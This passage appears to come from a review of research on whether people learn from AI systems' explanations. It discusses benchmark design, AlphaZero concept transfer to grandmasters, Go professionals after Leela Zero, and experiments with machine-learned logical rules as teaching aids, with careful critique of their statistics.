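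Some study designs need fewer people. Experts in one speciality may have more similar scores than a mixed group, and if the standard deviation fell to 10 points, 44 people per group would be enough. Longer tests help because a lucky guess affects the score less. Using baseline scores to adjust the final scores also helps. If the two correlate at 0.7, the number needed per group drops from 175 to about 90.

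The largest reduction in sample size comes from testing each person more than once. Soós and colleagues divided their 30 topics into three blocks and their 30 readers into three groups. Each group read one block as news stories, one as abstracts and one as posts, and the groups rotated so that every topic appeared in every form. The researchers could therefore compare each reader with themselves, which removed differences in general ability from the comparison. In the alloy example, if an engineer's scores with and without explanations correlated at 0.7, this crossover design would need about 53 people in total instead of 350.

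A crossover design needs several findings of similar difficulty, because nobody can learn the same one twice. It also assumes that what people learn from one explanation doesn't help them with the next finding. An engineer who learns from the first explanation to think about crystal structure may do the same with the second finding, which they are supposed to work on without an explanation. The design would then underestimate how much explanations help, and the error would be larger for explanations that taught a general idea well.

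### The Scientific Understanding Benchmark

The most developed proposal for which questions to ask is the Scientific Understanding Benchmark, which Gonzalez Barman and colleagues put forward in April 2023 and published in revised form a year later. They want scientists in each field to write tests of what-, why- and what-if questions about particular phenomena, and an independent committee to combine these tests into one open benchmark.

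Factual questions test whether somebody has the facts, why-questions test whether they can explain them, and what-if questions test whether they can reason about changed conditions. Some why-questions ask what two things have in common, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. What-if questions can ask how things would have turned out if the starting conditions had been different, or what will happen if somebody intervenes.

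*Examining the Scientific Understanding of Large Language Models in Particle Physics* (Caron, 2023), a set of slides for a physics conference, gives a worked version of such a test for the pendulum, with ten questions of each of three kinds. A correct answer earns 1 point for a what-question ("What is a pendulum?"), 3 for a why-question ("Why does the pendulum exhibit periodic behaviour?") and 6 for a what-if question ("What would happen if the string length doubled?"), so the maximum is 100. Someone who has memorised perfect answers to all the what- and why-questions but can't reason about changes would score 40.

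The weights are only a judgment about what matters, and adding the weighted scores together hides information. A person who answers every what-question, no why-questions and half of the what-if questions would also score 40, but a teacher would want to treat these two people very differently. Reporting the three scores separately would be better. It would fit the reason Gonzalez Barman and colleagues give for keeping the easier questions. When a reviewer objected that what-if questions alone should be enough, they replied that a test without the easier ones couldn't show how close someone was to answering what-if questions.

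The benchmark applies the same standard to people, machines and people aided by machines. Gonzalez Barman and colleagues argue that examiners judge students only by what they can do, so they should judge a language model the same way. Only the format changes, since people, with or without a machine, could take a multiple-choice test, while a language model would answer through a chat interface.

This even-handedness is convenient for comparing systems, but it needs care when measuring what a person has learned. The benchmark lets test-takers draw on outside sources for facts, so a person using a good model might score close to 100 on pendulums without having learned anything. That score would measure the person and the model together. To measure learning, researchers would have to give the person the same test, without help, before and after they read the AI's explanations.

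Equal scores may also mean different things for a language model and a person. The model's training data may have included the question or one very like it. If it did, a correct answer from an engineer who first read about the finding an hour ago is better evidence of being able to handle a new case. Gonzalez Barman and colleagues recommend keeping the answers off the internet, which reduces this problem but gets harder as more people use the benchmark.

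They also propose a test for teachers, in which a student takes a test, learns from the teacher, and takes a second test on the same material with different questions. The teacher takes a test too, which helps show whether a poor result comes from a teacher who doesn't understand the material or one who understands it but can't explain it. This is better than having a referee judge whether the student and teacher sound alike. But there is no control group, so in the invented example all 24 points would count as the AI's effect.

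Nobody appears to have built the full benchmark. The closest successor is *Towards a Large Physics Benchmark* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2025), a framework from some of the same researchers. It covers only fundamental physics and tests only language models. It replaces the what-, why- and what-if questions with multiple-choice questions, derivations with a single correct formula, and programming challenges. Experts rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, and a model's understanding score depends on the difficulty of the questions it gets right. Three other experts check every question.

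Difficulty is a questionable substitute for the original scheme. A derivation can be difficult because it takes four pages of algebra, and an easy-looking question about a broken spring can reveal that somebody doesn't know what makes a weight bob up and down. Barman and colleagues defend using difficulty by arguing that nobody can consistently solve hard derivations without going through the key steps. This is plausible for derivations but much less so for multiple choice, where they concede that an educated guess may be enough.

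Barman and colleagues published preliminary results. Four language models from 2025 answered all four sample questions correctly, so the questions did not reveal any differences between them. In the one programming challenge, six models wrote software to pick out a rare kind of particle collision, and the best came close to matching some specialised physics programs but not the strongest. No people took part. The researchers say comparing people with models is difficult because both would need to reason from the same information, and they leave tasks that people and models do together for later.

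### Testing people on new science

New findings are easier to test in one respect, because hardly anybody knows them already and there is little prior knowledge to subtract. In Soós and colleagues' study, the median reader got fewer than 20% of the questions right before reading, partly because readers could answer "I do not know" instead of guessing. That option is worth copying because it separates people who lack an idea from people who have the wrong one, and an explanation might help only one of those groups.

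Marking the answers is much harder, because perhaps nobody knows what happens to the new alloy when it contains twice as much nickel, whereas a physics teacher knows what happens to a pendulum when the string gets longer. Sometimes the researchers can find out by running the experiment or a trusted simulation. In mathematics, a formal proof can settle whether a variation on a theorem holds. A later section discusses tests of whether people have understood a proof.

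Gonzalez Barman and colleagues suggest asking what-if questions whose answers are still unknown and scoring them once scientists find out. They propose this for machines, but it works for people too. The engineers would write down their predictions, and the researchers would keep them until the results came in. Nobody could have copied or memorised the answers, so this would be an unusually clean test of transfer. However, the scores would take time to arrive, and because scientists tend to settle the easier questions first, the early scores would be weak evidence of how well the engineers handle the hard ones.

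Another way is to mark the reasoning instead of the conclusion. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) describes WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended what-if questions for language models, about half of them in science and technology. The questions have no single right conclusion. Each has its own marking scheme, based on the constraints and mechanisms that a good answer should respect. Examiners could use similar schemes for people, but they would have to know which constraints apply to the new finding, and for some AI results nobody knows that yet.

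An AI that predicts cracking accurately could produce thousands of questions and answers with very little effort, but if its answers were used as the key, the score would measure how well people agree with the AI. If it is wrong about nickel, engineers who have learned its mistake will score higher on those questions than engineers who understand the physics well enough to notice it. The researchers could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of the answers in the laboratory and reporting how people did on those.

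Having the AI write the questions is a separate risk, even when the answers are right. Hake worried about teachers who know what will be on the exam and go over nearly identical problems in class. He recommended drawing questions from a large pool so that teachers can't know which ones will come up. An AI that writes both the explanation and the test is in the same position as those teachers. Even if nobody intended it, the explanation could cover exactly the cases on the test, and readers would then do well on the test but badly on other questions.

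A sensible precaution is to have one model write the explanation without seeing the questions, and a different model or a person write the questions without seeing the explanation. This will not remove every shared error, because two models trained on the same literature may leave the same exception out of both the explanation and the questions.

People can check machine-written questions, but the right checks depend on whether the questions test comprehension or transfer. Soós and colleagues had a model write six questions from each paper's abstract, and people checked all 180, replacing any that had more than one plausible answer or couldn't be answered from the source. These rules are good for testing comprehension but too strict for testing transfer, because a question about a case the text never mentions may well need outside knowledge. The person checking transfer questions must already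 understand the finding.

There may be only a few dozen suitable specialists in the world, and researchers need some to help write or mark the test and others to take it. A specialist who helps with the test has to study the finding first and so can no longer take part as a learner. Graduate students in neighbouring fields are easier to recruit in large numbers, but explanations that suit them may not suit specialists, so their scores are a poor guide to what specialists would learn.

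Researchers could instead choose a finding from twenty years ago that the participants don't know, have an AI explain it, and mark their answers against a key that the field has long agreed on. This solves the marking problem and allows for hundreds of participants. However, the AI will have been trained on many textbook explanations of the old finding, refined over years of teaching. No such explanations exist for a result it found last week, so the test would probably overstate how well it explains new science.

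## Can experts learn what a superhuman system knows?

When people learn about a new finding, their answers are hard to mark because the right ones may be unknown. Board games largely avoid this problem. The best programs play chess and Go far better than any human, so a program can mark a professional's move. Centuries of recorded games also help researchers judge whether an idea is new.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it may use ideas that human players lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, came out in 2025.

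### Finding an idea that has no name

AlphaZero chooses a move in two stages. Its network estimates which moves in the current position are promising and who is likely to win. A search then tries out promising moves, the replies to them, and so on. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, v is a direction in the space of all possible lists.

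To find v, the researchers compare the line AlphaZero chose with one it rejected:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the layer's list t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its list t moves into the rejected line. The chosen line must never score lower on the concept than the rejected line, as we would expect if AlphaZero chose it for having more of the concept. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. In practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would meet the condition and make ‖v‖₁ as small as possible.

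Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and they were 2, 5 and 1 in the chosen line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 could be the concept, because they give the chosen line a higher score, 5 against 3. The weights 0, 0 and −1 could be too, because they give −1 against −4. A second rejected line with the numbers 2, 6 and 3 would rule out the first set of weights, which give it 6, more than the chosen line's 5. The second set would still fit, because it gives the new line −3, less than the chosen line's −1.

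One of the layers the researchers search has 16,384 numbers, so a single comparison leaves a huge number of candidates. To narrow them down, they add more rejected lines, including some that branch off a move or two later. If a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because its choice between them may have been arbitrary.

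Most of the chess ideas AlphaZero learned are probably in ordinary chess books. To find less familiar ones, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger, so it should score about 61% against the other. These positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.

The researchers also searched late layers of the network, a choice that research on a different chess network partly supports. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the second network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers might still hold the same human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

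### Testing the ideas on a machine first

Grandmasters have little time, so Schut and colleagues first tested whether a machine could learn each concept. They used a snapshot of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, as the student. They chose the latest snapshot that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that fit the concept, so the student could play chess but did not seem to have learned the concept.

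They split these positions at random into a training set and a test set. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on the training set, then measured how often both gave the highest probability to the same move on the test set. The student had not trained on the test positions, so it could not have memorised the answers.

A weak player will probably improve by studying almost anything a strong player does. To control for this, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. Students that went through the concept's positions 50 times reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

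This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues report the figure alongside their rule for choosing the student, so it is hard to tell how many concepts it removed because students didn't learn them and how many because no suitable student existed.

The novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The researchers passed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in each set. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of directions in the human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many directions they used. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

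AlphaZero's network may be a poor measure of what is new to people. It was trained on AlphaZero's games, so it could represent those games in more detail than human games even when both contain the same ideas. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective in chess, where almost any complex idea is related to a familiar one. The grandmasters' comments give some further evidence of novelty, describing one move as "something new" and one idea as "not natural".

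### Four grandmasters

All four grandmasters had held a world championship title and were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved puzzles to establish a baseline, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and the moves were the only explanation they received.

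| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total (inferred) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper reports the individual counts but not the totals. It lists the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, but the counts imply 9.

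In the paper's main example of success, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before studying it and two of the four afterwards. In one puzzle from the first round, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

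The 2023 version of the paper also describes a player who found AlphaZero's move before studying the concept but chose a wrong move afterwards. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking as a possible reason. A player who has just seen a series of strange and brilliant moves might well start to distrust a natural move.

### How much did the grandmasters learn?

All four players improved, but four is a small sample. If studying the lines had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still improve one time in 16. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

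Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the improvement about seven standard errors above zero. But this standard error is too small to fit their own counts. Players solve whole puzzles, so any concept whose score changed must have changed by at least one puzzle. The smallest standard error that fits both the counts and the reported average is about 0.32, which puts the improvement at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still reasonable evidence that scores rose, although the calculation treats concepts studied by the same player as independent.

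A bigger problem is working out why the scores rose. There was no control group, so the players might have improved just by getting used to this sort of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also raise the possibility that the lines prompted players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who look for such moves all the time. But the machine students that trained on one concept's positions also got better at random positions, which suggests those positions taught something more general than the concept.

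The researchers could have used the same kind of control for the grandmasters as for the machine students. For example, each player could have studied AlphaZero's lines for two concepts, then solved new puzzles on those two and on two they hadn't studied. If players had learned only to expect strange moves, they would have improved about equally on all four concepts. This would have required more puzzles but not more grandmasters.

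The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, which favors neither round on average. But each round had only four puzzles per concept, so a single easy one can change the score for that concept by 25 percentage points. This kind of luck may partly explain why the player who started lowest gained the most and the one who started highest gained the least, but it doesn't explain the rise in the average as easily.

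An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In some positions AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps an advantage, but others may have a second move that is nearly as good, and a player who chose it would get no credit. A player could also get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves without knowing what makes them good. Scoring each answer by how much it lowers the chance of winning would deal with the first problem and help with the second.

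The players took no later test, so they may have forgotten the ideas within a month. The study also tested only whether players could apply the ideas. Schut and colleagues concede that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what the positions for a concept have in common, and they had to write their own tentative descriptions. The grandmasters could explain individual moves quite well. One pointed out that a quiet queen move stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance. But it is hard to write a question about when a concept should fail if nobody can say what the concept is.

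Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see from its replies why their ideas fail. Go players have been able to do something like this since 2017.

### Go players after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and professionals began to study its games. In October 2017 programmers released Leela Zero, a free program that showed the moves it had evaluated, its estimated chance of winning after each, and how it predicted the game would continue. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) used the time between the match and Leela Zero's release to study what helps people learn.

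They had Leela Zero assess 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move, they calculated

gap = chance of winning after the program's move − chance of winning after the player's move

If the program's move would give a player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move would give 51%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points. It barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but fell markedly after the release of Leela Zero.

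Korean men have to do 18 to 24 months of military service, and players who were serving had little access to the programs. Their average gap stayed roughly flat while the other players' gap fell. The serving players are an imperfect version of the control group that the grandmaster study lacked. They entered at most one tournament a month, so their averages are noisy and could hide a modest improvement. They also missed out on practice and on conversations with other professionals, but this was also true of serving players before 2017, so it does not easily explain why the two groups diverged only after Leela Zero appeared.

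Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not from its moves alone. But unlike AlphaGo, Leela Zero also let players use it to analyze any position, including their own mistakes, and play against it as often as they wanted. Either of these features could have mattered more than the winning chances on the screen. The "reasoning" was lines of play and numbers, much like what the grandmasters saw. Newer models can also justify their actions in English, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that this may speed up human learning.

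According to *Computers and chess masters*, another study of Go, by Choi and colleagues, found that the quality of professionals' moves improved by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release. The improvement levelled off at about two points in less than two years. The study covered nearly 750,000 moves. Treacy (2025), in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*, reports that younger and weaker players gained the most and that the better moves led to more wins. The wins matter because an AI scored the moves, and players who had merely picked up its preferences would have had no particular reason to win more often.

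Professionals memorise openings, so they could have closed much of the gap by memorising Leela Zero's usual moves. Shin and colleagues found improvement only in each player's first 50 moves, as we would expect from memorisation. But 50 moves each is nearly half of an average match, and two games rarely share a full-board position that late. By then, players would have had to rely on patterns remembered from parts of the board, or on judgment.

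*Computers and chess masters*, a larger study that Shin and colleagues published in 2023, reports that the quality of individual decisions rose as play became more novel after superhuman programs appeared. A professional can't have memorised a truly new move from somebody else's game, but they could have found it at home with an AI program and remembered it, so novelty doesn't rule out copying the AI.

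Positions from the middle of a game are a better test, because players can prepare much less for them. Shin and colleagues found no improvement in these positions in their 2021 study. They suggest that the positions may be too complex and vary too much between matches for players to learn general lessons from the programs. If so, the professionals learned a lot about a limited range of positions, and the evidence that they can apply what they learned elsewhere is weak.

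The measure can't distinguish a player who has learned from one who is getting help during the game. Shin (2020) and two co-authors used it both to study learning and to detect AI-assisted cheating in a professional match.

Studies of playing style provide less direct evidence of understanding. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another, which it calls strategic tension. When tension is high, one move can affect the safety of several groups of stones. Tension in professional games has risen towards the level found in the strongest programs' games. General improvement probably doesn't explain the rise, because stronger players' games have less tension than weaker players' games.

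However, the rise began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, who could have learned little from them. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early search-based programs appeared around then, but this could be a coincidence. They also found that humans make more errors as fights accumulate in the later middle game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now play more complicated positions, but it is less clear how much better they handle them.

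Openings changed as well. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues found much more innovation in openings played between 2018 and 2021. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research which found that professional openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. Players can copy a new opening without understanding it, so these changes are also weak evidence of understanding.

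### From games to science

Schut and colleagues think their method could be used to find concepts in other AI systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. The method depends on comparing a chosen plan with rejected ones, and many scientific models, such as those that predict a protein's shape, don't make plans. It would be easier to adapt to a system that controls a machine or plans a series of experiments.

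Physicists and engineers already use other methods to extract knowledge from models and data. In *Explainable AI* (2026), Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo describe a method called SINDy for finding the equation that governs a system. Researchers give it a library of possible terms, such as a variable, its square or its sine, and it looks for the fewest terms that describe the data. Like the search for chess concepts, it relies on the assumption that a good idea needs only a few parts. A neural network can also help choose the variables. In one of their examples, a network reduces a video of a swinging pendulum to two numbers, the angle and how fast the angle is changing, and SINDy can then look for an equation relating them.

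An equation is much easier to teach than an unnamed direction in a chess network, because physicists have years of practice at reading equations. They can check an equation's units, see what happens when a term becomes very large, and compare it with laws they already know. But they still have to do this work to understand the equation.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls a model interpretable if people can follow how it produces its output, and explainable if they can also connect what it has learned to existing knowledge of the subject. The paper argues that a scientific discovery requires both. By this standard, the chess concepts are only partly interpretable. Schut and colleagues can locate them in the network and find positions that show them, but have connected them only tentatively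 to the ideas chess players already use.

Vinuesa and colleagues also describe work on turbulence that resembles the teachability filter. Researchers used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input contributes to a model's prediction, to find which structures in a turbulent flow mattered most. They then rewarded a second AI system for acting on those structures, and it learned to control the flow very effectively. The extracted information was clearly useful, but the learner was an AI system rather than a person.

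Extraction methods can mislead scientists too. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact can create "a false sense of understanding", and they want researchers to check that an explanation is stable and reflects what actually influences the model. A physicist could still learn nothing from an explanation that passes these checks, just as a grandmaster could get no use from a chess concept that passes both of Schut and colleagues' filters.

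Both reviews are mainly about building and analysing models, and much less about testing the scientists who read the results. Researchers in some fields could run such a test now. Engineers could study the flow structures that SHAP identified for several wing shapes, then predict which parts of the flow matter most around a new wing. Researchers could check these predictions against a simulation and compare them with those of a control group that studied the same flows without the SHAP results. Unlike a test in chess, this one would not have to score answers by whether they agree with the AI.

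## Do machine-written explanations teach better than studying examples alone?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves received no written explanations of them. Researchers at Imperial College London, the University of Bamberg and elsewhere have spent about ten years testing whether machine-written rules and sentences teach people more than examples alone. Michie's definition of ultra-strong machine learning requires that they do. The explanations helped people learn on a few problems and hurt them on one, but usually made no measurable difference.

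This work relies on inductive logic programming, a method in which a computer searches for a short set of logical rules that fits the examples it is given. People can read the rules, unlike the numbers inside a neural network. Scientists have used the method for decades, and King describes a 1992 project that used it to learn rules about how variants of the drug trimethoprim bind to an enzyme. The experiments on human learning have used much simpler material.

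### A rule that students could not find

The first experiment took place at the University of Osnabrück in December 2016, with 43 cognitive science students who knew some logic programming. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call it the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The researchers disguised the relation "is a grandparent of" as invented chemistry. Students saw facts about made-up substances, which corresponded to facts about mothers and fathers in a family tree, and had to work out when a reaction gives off heat.

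One of the 22 students who tried to find the rule from examples succeeded. The other 21 then got an average of 1.8 out of seven questions right. After they saw the rules the computer learned from the same examples, their average rose to 5.2. Practice can't explain most of the gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules without trying to find them first averaged 4.3.

The students' "explanation" was four lines of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each line gave one way for a reaction to give off heat. The rules are a result rather than an explanation, because they give no reason why the reactions behave as they do, and a student could answer the questions by applying them mechanically. Michie's definition doesn't separate a rule from the reasons for it, because the comparison group studies only the examples and gets neither.

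### When explanations did harm

For the next experiment, Ai and colleagues wanted a simple game, so they tried noughts and crosses in three preliminary trials. Explanations had no consistent effect, probably because most adults already play it well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, which has nine territories on three islands. Each territory holds one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations match the winning lines in noughts and crosses, but the board doesn't make this obvious.

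A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is still free. To win in two moves, the player makes two pairs at once while the opponent has none. The opponent can block only one, so the player wins with the other. To win in three moves, the player first makes one pair, which forces the opponent to block it, and then makes two.

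Participants practised on nine positions and found out after each choice whether they had picked the right move. People in the explanation group also saw the boards that would follow each move, with short captions. The caption for a winning move might read that the player now has two pairs and the opponent has none, and the caption for a poor move read that it didn't make enough pairs.

The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling scores at the start, half of them in each group. The explanations made no significant difference to scores on wins in one move. They improved scores on wins in two moves (p = .028, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations did nothing). Scores on wins in three moves fell after people received the explanations (p = .005). Testing three kinds of position makes a significant result by chance more likely, and a strict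 correction would require p to be below about .017. Only the evidence of harm, on wins in three moves, meets that threshold.

Ai and colleagues also asked other participants to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. For wins in two moves, 2 of 37 answers from online participants who had seen explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who hadn't. A small group of students did better with explanations, but nobody in any group described the three-move strategy well. These answers may understate what people knew, because the researchers mostly asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, but most participants who had seen the explanations still couldn't reproduce them.

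### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window. They propose that an explanation does harm if its rules are too complicated for people to learn, and fails to help if applying the rules takes as much mental work as solving the problem without them. They estimate mental work by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind at each step. The rule for winning in one move is to look for a winning move, which people would do anyway, so learning the rule saves no work.

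To estimate how hard a set of rules is to learn, they count how many sets of the same size somebody could write with the same vocabulary:

B = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of patterns a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so B = 32ⁿ and each extra rule multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Judging from the written answers, online participants could manage about two rules (roughly a thousand possibilities) and students about four (roughly a million). The full strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which allow roughly 34 billion possibilities.

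The researchers suggest that people did worse because they learned only part of the long strategy. This is plausible, since someone who remembers to make a pair but not what has to follow might choose worse moves than someone working things out from scratch.

But the limits of two and four rules came from the same experiment they are supposed to explain, so the experiment couldn't test whether the formula predicts harm in advance. Ai and colleagues also treat the lack of a significant effect on wins in one move as confirmation that the explanation didn't help. With 29 people per group, a study would miss a real effect of half a standard deviation about half the time.

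### Teaching the parts first

If people can learn only a few rules at once, teaching a long strategy in pieces might help. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, a sorting method that builds short sorted rows and merges them into longer ones by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Participants arranged fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time.

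Everyone practised both merging two sorted rows and sorting a jumbled one. Half practised merging first, and half practised sorting first. Within each half, one group saw explanations of merging, and the other saw blank boxes instead. Nobody saw explanations of sorting. A typical explanation showed that fruit C was lighter than fruit B and so had to go on the conveyor belt first. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a pattern-reasoning test were close to the average, which left about 20 in each group.

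The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting. People who learned merging first sorted better (p = .001). This effect of order is useful for anyone who writes explanations, but it may have another cause. All groups took the sorting test last, so people who learned merging first had practised sorting more recently. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out.

They also compared each person's weighings with those that 24 sorting programs would make. Of the 20 people who learned merging first and saw explanations, 7 used something like quicksort, another efficient method, in practice and 13 did in the test. Of the 20 who learned merging first without explanations, 2 used something like merge sort in practice and 9 did in the test. So the group that came closest to rediscovering merge sort had seen no explanation of merging. In their later paper on circuits,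 Ai and colleagues say the explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, but these counts don't support that.

The average scores for each strategy suggest the same result. Among people who learned merging first, they imply an overall average of about 0.75 with explanations and 0.83 without, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly sorted row. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

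### How to test a faulty circuit

Experts wrote the templates for all these captions by hand, which would be impractical for thousands of scientific findings. In the circuit trial described earlier, Ai and colleagues used language models to write the explanations instead.

The trial aimed to teach people to choose tests that split the possible faults in half. One of the circuits given to the learning program, which has five gates, shows how this works. A battery powers gates 1 and 2, which both feed gate 3. Gate 3 feeds gates 4 and 5, which both feed a lightbulb. Each gate, like the bulb, needs power from all of its inputs. The bulb is off because exactly one gate is broken, and all five are equally likely to be the broken one. Each test adds power at one point to see whether the bulb comes on.

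| Add power just after | Suspects if the bulb lights | Suspects if it stays off | Average number left | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.4 | 0.72 bits |
| Gate 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2.6 | 0.97 bits |
| Gate 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3.4 | 0.72 bits |

Adding power after gate 3 bypasses gates 1, 2 and 3, so the bulb lights if any of them is broken. Adding power after gate 4 tests only gate 4, though a beginner might expect it to bypass even more of the circuit. The bulb also needs power from gate 5, which still depends on the first three gates.

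The information in a test depends on q, the share of suspects in the smaller group:

information = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is largest, at 1 bit, when q is one half. A test that splits the suspects unevenly can identify the fault at once, but it usually leaves most of them. With five suspects, the closest split to half is three and two. The advantage of halving grows with the size of the circuit. With 16 gates in a row, halving the suspects always finds the fault in four tests, while checking the gates one by one from one end can take 15.

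The trial scored answers with this measure, so testing after gate 1 on the five-gate circuit would earn 74% of the marks (0.72 divided by 0.97), even though it is one of the worst choices. Such lenient scoring may have hidden part of the difference between people who understood halving and people who were guessing.

### From logical rules to prose

A logic program first learned the strategy in five steps, from working out which gates a test bypasses to choosing the most balanced split. Two small language models trained on computer code then described the learned rules in plain English. A larger model, DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three language models, used in place of human judges, rated the explanations from 1 to 10. The researchers checked texts from the top quarter for errors before choosing them for the trial.

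Participants had three short lessons, on finding the gates that power only one bulb, dividing gates into suspects and cleared ones, and choosing the best test. In the third lesson, the expert used 38 words to tell people to note the sizes of the two groups for each possible test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The machine-written explanation was more than 300 words. It introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and gave five numbered steps for using them. It also included reasons that the expert left out, for example that a balanced test eliminates the most possibilities.

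### No measurable benefit

Ai and colleagues analysed results from 144 people, of whom 40 studied without explanations, 62 with machine-written ones and 42 with expert ones. Each person answered five questions each on circuits, water pipes and lists. In the preregistered main analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = .32), pipes (p = .85) or lists (p = .41).

The expert explanations therefore didn't clearly help people in general either. They seemed to help only when the researchers looked separately at the 56 people who had started well. In this subgroup, people with expert explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuit questions than those who studied the examples without explanations, and 0.97 higher than those with machine-written explanations. Those with machine-written explanations did about as well as those with none (p = .75).

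This finding calls for caution. Ai and colleagues describe the subgroup as exploratory. They formed it by splitting people at the median of their performance on the first trial, and a single question is a poor measure of ability. If that trial was the first of the 15 test questions, people answered it after the lessons, so the explanations could have affected who counted as a strong starter. The subgroup also had fewer than 20 people per condition on average, so the effect is probably exaggerated.

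The researchers further divided the strong starters by reading time. The expert explanations helped slower readers with lists, but for water pipes the only sign of a benefit was among quicker readers on the harder questions. It is hard to think of a theory that would have predicted both results, and dividing a sample this many ways often produces a few significant results by chance.

### What the AI judges preferred

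The AI judges scored the machine-written explanations of circuits higher than most explanations that a language model wrote without help from the coding models. They also scored new machine-written explanations of the Island Game and merging higher than the hand-made captions from the earlier experiments, and rated those captions as too shallow and hard to follow. Yet the captions for wins in two moves were among the few explanations in this research that seem to have taught people anything.

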